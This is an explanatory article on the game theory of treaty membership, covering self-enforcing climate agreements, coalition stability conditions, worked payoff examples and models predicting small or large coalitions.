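# When countries join treaties: self-enforcing agreements, participation thresholds, climate clubs and restrictions on AI

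## Why joining a treaty is a strategic choice

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. No authority above the states can force them to sign one or comply with it. A treaty on a shared problem, such as a warming climate or an overfished sea, therefore works only if governments find it worth joining and staying in. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied that decision with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A government considering a climate treaty has to ask who else will join, because it benefits from other countries' emission cuts whether or not it joins. Economists call a treaty a self-enforcing agreement if countries join it and comply with it out of self-interest.

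### Consent, entry into force and exit

In 1969, states negotiated the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which sets the rules for making treaties. Under the convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980). In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) traces this principle to the 1648 Treaty of Westphalia, which established that states are sovereign and legally equal. He concludes that all international agreements are essentially voluntary.

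Joining usually takes several steps. Negotiators settle a text and representatives sign it. Where the treaty calls for ratification, signing only obliges a state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not become a party. The state formally consents to the terms when it ratifies the treaty, usually after approval at home. Even then the treaty binds nobody until it enters into force, which happens when the conditions in the text are met, often a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets no conditions, every negotiating state must consent first. The models leave out the gap between signing and ratifying, so in them a signatory is a country that the treaty binds, and every other country is an outsider.

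States can usually leave as well. Helfer's *Terminating Treaties* cites a random sample of 142 agreements, of which 60 percent had an exit clause, although more than half of the security agreements had none. The typical clause lets a state leave after six or twelve months' notice without giving reasons. If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only if the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it, and the state must give twelve months' notice. Withdrawals have been concentrated in a small share of treaties. Helfer counted 1,546 between 1945 and 2004, all from 191 of the 5,416 multilateral agreements in the data.

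The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, is a recent case. It took effect on 27 January 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026), and the country's exit from the wider UN climate convention is due in 2027. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein, 2026) describes the UN Environment Programme's October report, which projects about 0.1°C more warming under national pledges than was projected a year earlier. The report attributes the increase to the American withdrawal and to revised figures for past emissions.

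No police force punishes a state that stays in a treaty but breaks it. The injured party can go to the International Court of Justice, but nobody can force the offender to appear there or accept a penalty, according to a paper from the FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency.

### Public goods and three kinds of game

Voluntary membership matters more when a treaty's benefits also reach countries that don't join, as they do for many shared problems. *What Are Global Public Goods?* (Chin, 2021) defines a public good as one that is available to everyone and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. Fireworks are a local public good and national defence is a national one. A global public good, such as a stable climate, reaches every country whether or not it contributed. *Global Public Goods* (Buchholz and Sandler, 2021) also lists the eradication of infectious diseases, the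 preservation of peace and the containment of financial crises. A country free-rides when it enjoys the benefits of others' efforts without making a matching effort.

Whether free-riding undermines cooperation depends on the payoffs. The basic tool for analyzing them is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. If every country burns coal and none would gain by stopping alone, then all of them burning coal is a Nash equilibrium, even if they all dislike the result.

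Researchers often use three games to study treaties. One is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all would gain if all cooperated. Emission cuts fit this game when each country saves money by leaving the cuts to others and all suffer from the resulting warming.

In a chicken game, a player gains by cooperating only if few others cooperate, so some players cooperate and some do not. Suppose two countries share a polluted lake. Each would rather clean it up alone than leave it polluted, but would much prefer that its neighbour did the work.

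In a coordination game, a country benefits from cooperating only if enough others cooperate, so both full and zero cooperation can last. The tipping point is the number of other members beyond which a country is better off joining than staying out. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, cite MARPOL, the agreement on oil pollution from ships. A new tanker standard was worth adopting once enough coastal states could be expected to close their ports to ships that didn't meet it.

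Countries can face one game in dealing with a shared problem and a different one in deciding whether to join a treaty on it. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett showed that when the decision whether to cut pollution is a prisoner's dilemma, the decision whether to join a treaty on it is a game of chicken. Each country would rather stay outside, but if too few others have joined, it does better to join. Penalties on outsiders, such as tariffs, can turn the same decision into a coordination game. Treaty designers can do little about the physics of the atmosphere, but they have more influence over which game governments play when they decide whether to join.

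### A worked example

The dilemma is easier to see with numbers, and a set that Barrett and Dannenberg used in a laboratory experiment will do. Suppose there are N identical countries, each of which either acts on a shared problem or does nothing. A country that does nothing gets 5, plus 2 for every other country that acts. A country that acts gets 2 for every country that acts, itself included. If *h* is the number of other countries that act, then:

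- doing nothing pays 5 + 2*h*;
- acting pays 2(*h* + 1), or 2 + 2*h*.

The difference is always 3 in favour of doing nothing. With ten countries the payoffs run as follows.

| Other countries that act | Payoff from doing nothing | Payoff from acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 9 | 23 | 20 |

In every row, a country gets a higher payoff by not acting, so the only Nash equilibrium is that no country acts and each gets 5. If all ten acted, each would get 20. But that outcome is not self-enforcing, because any one country could raise its payoff from 20 to 23 by stopping while the other nine kept acting.

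The problem arises because an action can benefit the world as a whole but leave the country that takes it worse off. A country that counts only its own gains and losses sees a loss of 3 from acting, because it gives up 5 and gets back 2. The nine other countries also gain 2 each, 18 in all, so the world gains 15.

The example has this structure with three or more countries. It requires that a country's private gain from inaction (5) exceed its own benefit from its action (2), and that the benefit to each country when all N countries act (2 × N) exceed 5. With only two countries, the second condition fails because 2 × 2 = 4, so both are better off if neither acts.

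Real countries differ in size, wealth and exposure to harm, and they choose how much to do as well as whether to act. They also deal with each other repeatedly, so the threat of later punishment might deter a country from defecting. Barrett considers a pact, known as Grim, in which all countries cooperate until one defects, after which none ever cooperates again. If governments care enough about the future, no country gains by defecting first. But after a defection, every country, including the punishers, would be better off if they all resumed cooperating. Diplomats can renegotiate, so they probably would, and a government that expects this has little reason to fear the threat. Milder punishments are more believable, but the harm that the punishers do to themselves grows with their number. Repetition can therefore sustain full cooperation among a few countries but fail among many, with the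 limit depending on the payoffs.

### How much countries do without a treaty

In the example, countries do nothing without a treaty because acting is a yes-or-no choice. When they can choose how much to do, each does a little for its own benefit. Nordhaus calculated how little each would do about climate change, using a simple model in which countries differ only in size.

The social cost of carbon is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world. Suppose it is $50. An efficient policy would cut emissions everywhere until avoiding one more ton cost $50, which a carbon price of $50 would achieve. But a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers only a tenth of the damage from each ton it emits, so if it considers only its own interest, it stops cutting when avoiding the next ton would cost more than $5. In general, a country acting alone sets a carbon price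 equal to its share of world output times the global social cost of carbon.

To get the world average, weight each country's price by its size. That multiplies each share by itself, and the sum of the squared shares is the Herfindahl index, which economists otherwise use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market. So:

average carbon price without a treaty = Herfindahl index × efficient carbon price.

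With ten equal countries, each share is 0.1, each square is 0.01 and the index is 0.1, so the world makes 10 percent of the efficient effort. With actual shares of world GDP, the index is about 12 percent. Nordhaus compares this with RICE-2010, a more detailed climate-economy model with 12 regions, in which the price without cooperation is 11 percent of the efficient price.

The figure is as high as 12 percent in large part because world output is concentrated in a few big economies. A big country keeps more of the benefit of its own emissions cuts, so it has more reason to make them on its own. If the world consisted of two hundred countries of equal size, the figure would be half of one percent. With output distributed as it actually is, there is about as much free-riding as there would be among eight equal countries.

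The formula assumes that damage is proportional to output and that all countries emit equally per dollar produced. It also assumes that governments act on their national economic interest, which leaves out ideology and short-sightedness. The result for the carbon price holds under other assumptions about the cost of cutting emissions, but the matching result for the size of the cuts is more sensitive to them. The formula is still a useful benchmark because it shows what a treaty has to improve on. If every country promises only what it would have done anyway, an agreement can have full membership and add nothing to the 12 percent.

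### Joining, depth and compliance

That possibility is a reason to separate three questions about any treaty: which countries join (participation), how much the treaty requires of them (depth), and whether they do what it requires (compliance).

A treaty that demands more of its members gives each country more reason to stay out. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett describes a choice between a "narrow but deep" treaty and a "broad but shallow" one. He favours the second for climate change, because spreading the work over more countries lowers its total cost. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and each country's cost rises with the square of its emissions cut, as in Nordhaus's model. If three of them cut emissions by half, the world total falls by 15 percent. If all ten cut by 15 percent, the total falls by the same amount at less than a third of the cost.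 Countries still free-ride in the broad treaty, by each promising too little.

States mostly do what their treaties require, even though few treaties specify punishments for those that do not. Scholars disagree about why. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes credit a norm of keeping agreements, and doubt that sanctions are needed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom answer that states comply easily because they avoid burdensome treaties. Barrett adopts the Chayeses' premise in one version of the model, assuming that every country keeps every promise it makes. Cooperation can still fail badly, because no norm obliges a country to join a treaty.

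A more general reason to put participation first is that members can also escape their obligations by giving notice and leaving, so a penalty for cheating is of little use if leaving carries no penalty. Barrett argues that the worst a cheating member can do is behave as it would outside the treaty, so any credible penalty big enough to keep it from leaving is also big enough to keep it from cheating. This argument depends on the other members noticing the cheating, which is easier for some activities than for others. Where cheating can be detected, the hard part is getting countries to join a treaty that asks something of them, and most of the models assume compliance in order to focus on that problem.

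## Why the basic model predicts small coalitions

The standard model of treaty membership began as a theory of cartels. Firms in a cartel limit their output to keep the price high, while a firm outside can sell as much as it likes at that price. Each firm therefore wants a cartel to exist but would rather stay outside it. In 1983, Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues set out the conditions under which a cartel keeps its members and attracts no others. Environmental treaties have the same free-rider problem, and Michael Hoel in 1992, Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco in 1993, and Barrett, in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), applied the cartel conditions to them. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues review the large literature that followed in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026). They report that in the founding papers,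 typically only two or three countries join without an extra inducement.

### Two stages and two conditions

In the model, *N* identical countries first decide whether to join a single treaty. The *k* signatories then choose their actions together to maximize the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider maximizes its own payoff. Because countries anticipate these choices when deciding whether to join, economists solve the model backwards, starting with what a coalition of each size would do.

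Write M(*k*) for the payoff of each member of a coalition of *k* countries, and O(*k*) for the payoff of each outsider. The coalition is stable if it meets two conditions:

- internal stability: M(*k*) ≥ O(*k* − 1), so that no signatory gains by leaving;
- external stability: O(*k*) ≥ M(*k* + 1), so that no outsider gains by joining.

The "− 1" is there because a signatory considering leaving compares its payoff with what it would get outside a treaty with one fewer member. Outsiders often do better than the signatories of the same treaty, but that alone does not make the treaty unstable.

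A coalition holds together because its members adjust their efforts to its size. When another country joins, the existing signatories may do more, because their efforts now benefit one more member, and they may do less when a country leaves. The FAO paper describes this as a way of rewarding cooperation and punishing free-riding. The punishment is believable because the remaining signatories are only doing what is now best for them as a group, but it may be quite mild.

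### When action is all or nothing

In the earlier example, doing nothing is worth 5 to a country, and each action is worth 2 to every country. Outsiders never act, so if all *k* signatories act, each gets 2*k*. If they do nothing, each gets 5. Two signatories would get only 4 each by acting, so they do nothing. Three would get 6 each, so they act, and every outsider gets 5 + 6 = 11.

A coalition of three is stable. If one member left, the other two would stop acting, and the country that left would get 5 instead of 6. A fourth country would get 8 if it joined, compared with 11 if it stayed out. Larger coalitions are unstable because if one member left, the others would keep acting, and the country that left would gain the usual 3 by stopping. This holds for any N of at least three.

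Kováč and Schmidt (2019), in *A simple dynamic climate cooperation model*, solve the general version, in which acting costs a country *c* and gives every country a benefit of *b*. The stable size is *c*/*b* rounded up to a whole number, so here 5/2 gives 3. They also point out that a treaty with no members can persist, because the first country to join would change nothing. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, exclude such cases by assuming that an indifferent country joins.

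The model does not determine which three countries join, and each country would rather stay out and get 11 than join and get 6. The FAO paper suggests that differences between countries would make it easier to settle who joins, since some gain more from joining than others. But Kováč and Schmidt note that no country would want to be known as cooperative, because others could then expect it to join while they stayed out.

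Each action adds the same amount, 2N − 5, to the world total, so three of the N possible actions produce 3/N of the possible gain. That is 30 percent with ten countries and 3 percent with a hundred.

The coalition grows if acting becomes more expensive. The following figures are for ten countries, with the benefit of each action still at 2.

| Cost of acting | Stable coalition | Possible gain if all act | Gain from the treaty |
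|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 170 | 34 |
| 5 | 3 | 150 | 45 |
| 9 | 5 | 110 | 55 |
| 15 | 8 | 50 | 40 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When acting costs 19, all ten countries join, because nine would not find it worth acting without the tenth. But each country then gets 20, only slightly more than the 19 it would get without a treaty.

Karp and Simon point out that technology policy can reduce the gain from a treaty by lowering costs. If an invention cut the cost from 9 to 5, the possible gain would rise from 110 to 150, but the gain from the treaty would fall from 55 to 45 because two signatories would leave. A smaller cost reduction that left membership unchanged would increase the treaty's gain.

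### When countries choose how much to do

Most countries can choose how much pollution to remove. In one of Barrett's versions of the model, every country gains *w* from each unit of pollution that any country removes. Removing *q* units costs a country *cq*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

A country acting alone stops when the next unit would cost *w*, which happens at *w*/*c* units. Call that amount one unit of effort. A coalition of *k* counts the benefit to all its members, so each of them makes *k* units of effort. The signatories together contribute *k*² and the outsiders N − *k*. If payoffs are measured in multiples of *w*²/*c*, total effort gives every country its benefit, and the cost to a country is half the square of its own effort:

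- M(*k*) = *k*² + N − *k* − *k*²/2
- O(*k*) = *k*² + N − *k* − 1/2

Internal stability requires M(*k*) ≥ O(*k* − 1). Written out, this is

*k*² + N − *k* − *k*²/2 ≥ (*k* − 1)² + N − (*k* − 1) − 1/2.

N cancels, and the rest simplifies to

*k*² − 4*k* + 3 ≤ 0, or (*k* − 1)(*k* − 3) ≤ 0.

The inequality holds only when *k* is between 1 and 3. External stability requires *k*(*k* − 2) ≥ 0, which means at least two signatories. A stable treaty therefore has two or three signatories, and with three, each is indifferent between staying and leaving. Barrett includes the third country, while Nordhaus, who derives the same result for carbon prices, leaves it out for simplicity.

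The condition does not depend on the number of countries, the size of the damage or the cost of preventing it. A treaty on a very harmful pollutant would therefore have no more members than one on a mildly harmful pollutant. The FAO paper gives figures for ten countries, each of which gets 3,800 without a treaty.

| Signatories | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | A signatory that left would get |
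|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 3,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 4,600 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 6,200 |
| 5 | 7,000 | 11,800 | 8,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 32,600 |

If all ten countries joined, each would get more than five times what it gets without a treaty. But a country that stayed out while the other nine joined would get 32,600.

Karp and Simon explain why the coalition stops at three by splitting the decision to join into two steps. A country joining as member number *k* first raises its own effort from 1 to *k* − 1, the level of the existing members, while their effort stays the same. This makes it worse off by (*k* − 2)²/2. Then all *k* members raise their effort from *k* − 1 to *k*, because there is now one more of them to benefit. This makes the new member better off by 1/2, however large the coalition is. The loss equals the gain for the third member and exceeds it for every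 later one. For the tenth, the loss is 64 times the gain.

By Karp and Simon's calculation, a treaty with three signatories captures 12(N − 2)/[N(N − 1)²] of the possible gain, where N is the number of countries. This share is 100 percent with three countries, 12 percent with ten and about 0.1 percent with a hundred. The share falls faster than in the all-or-nothing example because the efficient effort per country now grows with the number of countries that benefit.

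Allowing more than one treaty helps a little. Nordhaus finds that ten identical countries would form five pairs, each with its own agreement. The average carbon price would double, from a tenth of the efficient level to a fifth. If countries differed in size, the largest would pair with the second largest, the third with the fourth, and so on. Nordhaus suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between China and the United States could be such a pair.

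### Why large coalitions form when there is little to gain

So far, each unit of pollution removed has had the same benefit, however much other countries have already removed. Barrett also considered diminishing benefits, where each further unit removed brings less benefit than the one before. Countries outside the treaty then respond to the signatories' cuts by cutting less, because further cuts are worth less to them. In this version, the signatories choose their cuts first and take that response into account. The stable coalition can have any number of members, up to full participation, depending on costs and benefits.

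The table applies Barrett's equations to ten countries to show when a stable coalition becomes large. The cost ratio compares how steeply each country's marginal cost rises with how steeply the world's marginal benefit falls. A low ratio means that pollution is cheap to remove relative to the harm it does.

| Cost ratio | Effort without a treaty, as a share of the efficient effort | Share of attainable net benefit lost without a treaty | Stable coalition |
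|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 percent | 20 percent | 3 |
| 0.1 | 92 percent | 0.7 percent | 6 |
| 0.01 | 99 percent | less than 0.01 percent | 10 |

All ten countries join when the pollution is so cheap to remove that they would have removed nearly all of it without a treaty, but only three join when a treaty could achieve a lot. Barrett called this the paradox of cooperation. Nordhaus calls it the small coalition paradox and summarizes the literature as showing that coalitions tend to be either small or shallow.

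The large coalitions form because signatories gain from moving first. If removing pollution is cheap, outsiders readily make up for what the signatories leave undone. Members of a small coalition can exploit this by each removing less pollution than an outsider. They then fare better than outsiders, so more countries join until joining no longer makes a country better off. In the table's middle row, for example, five signatories would each remove less than an outsider and end up better off. If all ten countries moved at the same time, this advantage would disappear, and not even two countries would stay together at any of the three cost ratios.

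Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza, in *Climate coalitions cannot avert the crisis only by moving first*, conclude that the paradox is not much of a paradox, because the low costs that make outsiders so responsive also give every country reason to make most of the emission cuts on its own. Severe damage can also enlarge a coalition in their model, but the resulting large coalitions would have to remove more pollution than countries emit, which the model rules out.

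Treaties on costly problems fail for a different reason. The FAO paper points out that when many countries share a problem, each causes only a small part of it. If one leaves the treaty, the others lose little, so they have little reason to reduce their own contributions in response. The country that leaves saves the whole cost of its contribution. The punishment for leaving is therefore small compared with the saving. The repeated game in Barrett's 1994 paper leads to the same conclusion.

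Part of the later debate concerned a technical flaw in equations of this kind, which can have countries removing more pollution than they produce. In 2006, Effrosyni Diamantoudi and Eftichios Sartzetakis considered only cases in which every country still emits something, and found that a stable coalition has at most four members, however many countries there are. In the same year, Santiago Rubio and Alistair Ulph let emissions fall to zero but no further, and found that larger coalitions can be stable at that limit. The two results differ on how large a stable coalition can be, but they do not overturn Barrett's point that large ones achieve little.

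That point rested mainly on simulations with particular numbers until Finus, Furini and Rohrer proved it analytically in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (2024), thirty years after the original paper. In *The Stackelberg vs. Nash-Cournot Folk-theorem in International Environmental Agreements* (2024), the same economists proved for a general payoff function that coalitions are larger when signatories move first. Others had mostly assumed this without proof.

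### How much depends on the shape of costs

A proof for one family of equations does not show that those equations are right. Karp and Simon noticed that in every cost function in the literature, marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) rose at a steady or increasing rate, which standard economics does not require. They proved that if benefits are proportional to total effort, this property alone limits a stable coalition to three members, or to two if marginal cost rises at an increasing rate.

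Without that property, a stable coalition can be of any size. A country gains from joining because everyone else then makes more effort. If marginal cost flattens out at the right point, one more member can raise everyone's effort so much that the gain may outweigh what the new member sacrifices. But the flattening has to be considerable. For ten countries to stay together in the earlier model, marginal cost would have to rise at least 64 times more slowly beyond the effort that nine members would choose. A coalition of three would also remain stable, so countries could still get stuck at that size.

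Karp and Simon argue that such flattening is common when countries can choose between technologies, such as replacing coal with gas or solar power. Suppose every country gains 1 when any country eliminates its emissions, and 0.5 when any country halves them. Gas halves a country's emissions at a cost of 0.6, and solar eliminates them at a cost of 5.2. Ten signatories would choose solar, which gives each of them 10 − 5.2 = 4.8, compared with 5 − 0.6 = 4.4 from gas. Nine would choose gas, which gives each of them 3.9, compared with 3.8 from solar. If one of the ten left, the other nine would therefore switch to gas. The country that left would get 4.5, less than the 4.8 it gets as a signatory, so it stays.

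But if solar cost 5.05 instead of 5.2, nine signatories would also choose it. One of the ten could then leave and the others would still use solar, so the only stable coalition would be a pair of countries using gas. Karp and Simon acknowledge that large coalitions can be sensitive to such numbers. Their result refutes the claim that self-enforcing treaties must be small whenever much is at stake, but negotiators can hardly rely on it, since nobody knows national costs that precisely.

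Fixed costs, which a country pays in full however much it contributes, can also change the outcome. Finus and Furini (2024) added them to the model in *Global Public Good Agreements with Fixed Costs*, with and without cost sharing among signatories. They distinguish six scenarios in their summary for a University of Bologna *Research Seminar* (2024) and report that in some, both the stable coalition and the gain from cooperation are large.

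Other changes to the model make coalitions bigger but not much more useful. One adds adaptation, such as building sea walls, which protects only the country that pays for it. When a country's neighbours cut emissions, it needs less adaptation, and this can make its own emission cuts more worthwhile. If the effect is strong enough, cuts by some countries encourage cuts by others, and even full participation can be stable. Finus, Furini and Rohrer found in *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters* that large coalitions still gain little, except when adaptation and emission cuts make each other more valuable, and they see no evidence for that.

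Differences between countries can make a treaty larger without cutting emissions much further. Grabisch and colleagues describe work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large coalitions form only if they include countries that benefit a lot from emitting and suffer little from pollution, and those countries contribute little. Eichner and Pethig included international trade in their model and found that larger treaties could be self-enforcing, but that they reduced emissions only slightly compared with no treaty, however many countries signed.

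### Asking less of more countries

In the basic model, signatories maximize their joint payoff, so a treaty with more members demands more of each. With ten members, each makes ten times the effort it would make alone. Negotiators could instead agree to less effort from each member. In *Modesty Pays*, Finus (2004) considers this possibility after observing that some real treaties have more members and more success than the standard model predicts. According to Karp and Simon, Barrett (2002) and Finus and Maus (2008) showed that coalitions with modest aims can achieve more than ambitious ones.

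The earlier model needs only a small change to show how. Suppose signatories count only a share *s* of their joint benefit when they set the treaty's terms. Each then makes *e* = *sk* units of effort instead of *k*, and the condition for internal stability becomes

*e*² − 4*e* + 1 + 2*s* ≤ 0.

With *s* = 1 this is the same condition as before. Smaller values of *s* give the following results for ten countries.

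| Share of joint benefit counted | Largest stable coalition | Effort per signatory | Share of possible gain captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 3 | 12 percent |
| One half | 6 | 3 | 24 percent |
| One third | 10 | 3.3 | 45 percent |

A signatory makes about the same effort in all three treaties. When the treaty counts only a third of the benefit, ten countries can make that effort instead of three, and the gain nearly quadruples. This is a stronger argument for a broad but shallow treaty than the savings from spreading the work across more countries, because here ten countries would not stay in the deeper treaty.

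Even so, the condition limits depth. However small *s* is, *e* cannot exceed 2 + √3, so no stable treaty of this type can require a country to do more than about 3.7 times what it would do alone. The efficient effort is ten times what a country would do alone when there are ten countries, and a hundred times when there are a hundred. A shallow treaty that all hundred countries joined would achieve only about 5 percent of the possible gain, though this is still far more than the 0.1 percent from a deep treaty with three members.

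The modest terms also have to last. Once all ten countries had joined, they could all gain by agreeing to do more, but if governments expected the treaty to tighten, some would leave or never join. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) studies modest treaties over time and finds that membership can be large and keep growing if signatories cooperate only partially.

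## Models that predict large or universal membership

A country thinking about leaving a treaty has to guess what the remaining signatories will do. In the basic model, they stay together and each does a little less. *The case of two self-enforcing international agreements for environmental protection* (Osmani and Tol, 2006) lists this among the literature's standard assumptions. In the earlier example in which ten countries choose how much to do, each gets 20,000 if all ten join. A country that leaves gets 32,600 if the other nine keep cooperating, but only 3,800 if they stop. It would get 20,600 if seven signatories remained and 15,800 if six did. So a country would stay in a universal treaty if it expected its exit to leave six signatories or fewer.

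In most models that predict large coalitions, countries have reason to expect that if one of them leaves, the others will react severely. The main dispute is whether the remaining countries would do so, since a severe reaction usually hurts them too.

### Punishments that the punishers would carry out

The threat in the Grim pact is hard to believe, because countries would rather resume cooperating than carry it out. Economists call a treaty renegotiation-proof if the countries meant to punish a defection would not prefer to cancel the punishment.

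Barrett tested a milder rule called Getting-Even. Under this rule, a country that defects once must cooperate for one round while all the others do nothing. Then everyone cooperates again.

In the all-or-nothing example, a country gets 5 from doing nothing, and each action is worth 2 to every country. If three countries cooperate, each gets 6 a round. A country that defects gets 9 in that round and 2 in the next, when it acts alone. Its total of 11 is less than the 12 it would have got by cooperating in both rounds, so defecting leaves it worse off. The two punishers each get 7 in the punishment round, more than the 6 they get from full cooperation, so they have no reason to cancel the punishment.

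With four countries, the punishers still get 7 each, but full cooperation would give them 8 each, so they would rather forgive the offender, and the threat of punishment fails. With ten countries, they would get 7 each from punishing and 20 each from full cooperation.

In general, if acting costs a country *c* and gives every country a benefit of *b*, this rule can sustain full cooperation among at most 1 + *c*/*b* countries. Barrett proves that no other renegotiation-proof punishment does better. When *c* is 4 and *b* is 3, the limit is two countries. When *c* is 149 and *b* is 1, the limit is 150 countries, but each gains only 1 from full cooperation, a benefit of 150 minus a cost of 149. With the first pair of values, 150 countries would each gain 446 from full cooperation, but they could not sustain it.

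The limit is the same as the largest full coalition in the two-stage model, so repeating the game does not raise it in this example. Using fewer punishers would not raise it either, because the countries that kept acting during the punishment would be worse off than under full cooperation and would want to cancel the punishment.

Two separate treaties can avoid this objection if members of one have no say in the other's punishments. Suppose six countries form two treaties of three. If one country defects, its two partners get 13 each by doing nothing for a round and 12 each by forgiving it, so they have reason to punish it, and all six countries can cooperate. Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, describes a similar result by Asheim and colleagues, who found that two agreements can be better for some countries than a single global treaty and worse for none.

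In the two-stage model, a second treaty helps only when there are few countries. Tol explains on VoxEU that two small groups of signatories can then include most countries. When there are many countries, the first small group leaves almost all of them outside, and a second small group changes little.

Nordhaus compares punishments that hurt the punishers to a doomsday device, and finds them especially unattractive when used against a country that contributes little. One reason to prefer tariffs is that they can instead benefit the countries that impose them.

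Technology also affects whether a threat is believable. Harstad notes that a country with plenty of renewable energy gains less from burning fossil fuels, so it has less reason to break a promise to cut emissions, but it is also less willing to punish others by emitting more. The best self-enforcing treaty may require more or less investment in green technology than would otherwise be efficient, depending on which promise is harder to enforce.

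### A treaty that dissolves when a country leaves

Parkash Chander and Henry Tulkens studied the problem with cooperative game theory, which examines what groups of players can secure for themselves. The core is the set of ways to divide the total payoff that no group can improve on by breaking away. When pollution crosses borders, a breakaway group's payoff depends on what everyone else does. In *The Core of an Economy With Multilateral Environmental Externalities* (1994), Chander and Tulkens noted that how to specify the others' behaviour had long been a major unsolved problem. They assumed that when a group breaks away, the remaining countries split up and each acts in its own interest.

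With ten identical countries, this assumption makes full participation stable, because each country gets 20,000 if all ten stay and would get less by leaving, alone or with others. A country that left alone would get 3,800. Five countries that left together would get 7,000 each, and nine would get 16,600 each.

A treaty between unequal countries may also need transfers. Suppose each unit of pollution removed is worth 4 to country A and 1 each to countries B and C, and removing *q* units costs any of them *q*²/2. The efficient treaty has each country remove 6 units, which leaves B and C with a net benefit of 0 each, compared with 5.5 each if all three countries acted alone. If A pays B and C 10 each, all three are better off with the treaty than without it.

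| Country | No treaty | Efficient treaty | With transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 54 | 34 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 5.5 | 0 | 10 |

Without transfers, B and C would be better off with no treaty. With transfers, no country or pair can gain by breaking away if the rest split up. For example, A and B would get a total of 30 on their own, compared with 44 in the treaty. In the published version of the paper, Tulkens and Chander proved that, given their assumption about the other countries, cuts and transfers can always be arranged so that no smaller group does better alone. The model therefore predicts that every country will join, however many there are.

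This depends on the remaining countries splitting up. If B left but A and C kept working together, B would get 10.5, slightly more than the 10 it gets by staying. A and C would want to keep working together, because they get 30 in total that way and 21.5 if they split. In the ten-country example, the nine remaining countries would each get 16,600 by staying together and 3,800 by dissolving the treaty.

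Chander (2003), in *The Gamma-Core and Coalition Formation*, defends the assumption by arguing that coalitions can merge or break up freely and that countries care about where the process ends. The nine might then accept a temporary breakup if it brought the tenth back, since each would get 20,000 instead of 16,600. But the tenth has a reason to hold out, because it would get 32,600 if the others resumed cooperating without it.

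### Exits that set off other exits

A country might also stay because it expects its own exit to make leaving worthwhile for others. Economists call countries farsighted if they consider the whole chain of reactions to their own actions. A coalition is farsightedly stable if no country gains by starting such a chain. In Harstad's illustration, countries can leave but can't return. The table applies this rule to the ten-country example.

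| Signatories | Each signatory gets | If one leaves, the treaty shrinks to | The first to leave ends up with | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5,600 | 3 | 6,200 | No |
| 5 | 7,000 | 3 | 6,200 | Yes |
| 6 | 8,800 | 5 | 11,800 | No |
| 7 | 11,000 | 5 | 11,800 | No |
| 8 | 13,600 | 5 | 11,800 | Yes |
| 9 | 16,600 | 8 | 26,200 | No |
| 10 | 20,000 | 8 | 26,200 | No |

A coalition of three is stable, as in the basic model. Four is not, because one country can leave and the other three will stay. Because four is unstable, five is stable. If one of the five left, another would follow, and the first would end up with 6,200 instead of 7,000. Eight is stable for the same reason, since an exit would reduce the treaty to five members. A treaty with eight members would capture 76 percent of the possible gain, compared with 12 percent for three.

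In the all-or-nothing example, the stable sizes are three, six and nine. Harstad also cites work by Ray and Vohra in which the sequence continues from eight to 13 and 20. Their model lets countries that leave a treaty form their own.

*Self-enforcing climate coalitions for farsighted countries* (Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, 2022) applies the idea to unequal countries in a model of the economy and the climate. If governments are patient, the number of signatories is always a Tribonacci number, one of a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three: 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 81, 149 and so on. If the world had 149 countries, all of them would join a single treaty, but if it had 150, one would stay out. Differences in capital or productivity don't affect the number of signatories in this model, and the result also holds if countries can renegotiate.

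Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis (2015), in *International Environmental Agreements*, use foresight to connect the cooperative approach with the standard model. They give conditions under which there is a unique set of farsighted treaties. These treaties can be much larger than those in the standard model, but they are not always efficient.

These threats are more believable than a promise to dissolve the treaty, because each country that leaves does so in its own interest. But further departures still hurt the remaining countries as a group. If one of eight signatories left, the other seven would get 77,000 in total by staying together, but only 58,600 if two more of them left. They therefore have a reason to strike a deal that stops the chain. If the first country expected such a deal, it would leave, because with seven signatories it would get 20,600 instead of 13,600. So anything that makes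 a coalition of seven more durable can undermine the coalition of eight.

Changing conditions can have the same effect. The payoffs in the table are fixed, but pollution accumulates and countries change their emissions gradually. A chain of exits that deters a country at one level of pollution might not deter it at another. In *The Size of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Wagener and de Zeeuw (2011) found that countries' incentives to be members change with the stock of pollution.

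De Zeeuw (2008), in *Dynamic effects on the stability of international environmental agreements*, combined farsighted reactions with gradual changes in emissions. Large coalitions could still be stable, but only when the damage from emissions was small compared with the cost of cutting them, and there is then less reason for a treaty to require large cuts.

Vosooghi and colleagues' model also includes a changing climate but produces large coalitions. The difference may come from its unusually convenient equations, in which the best carbon price depends on current output but not on future output or consumption.

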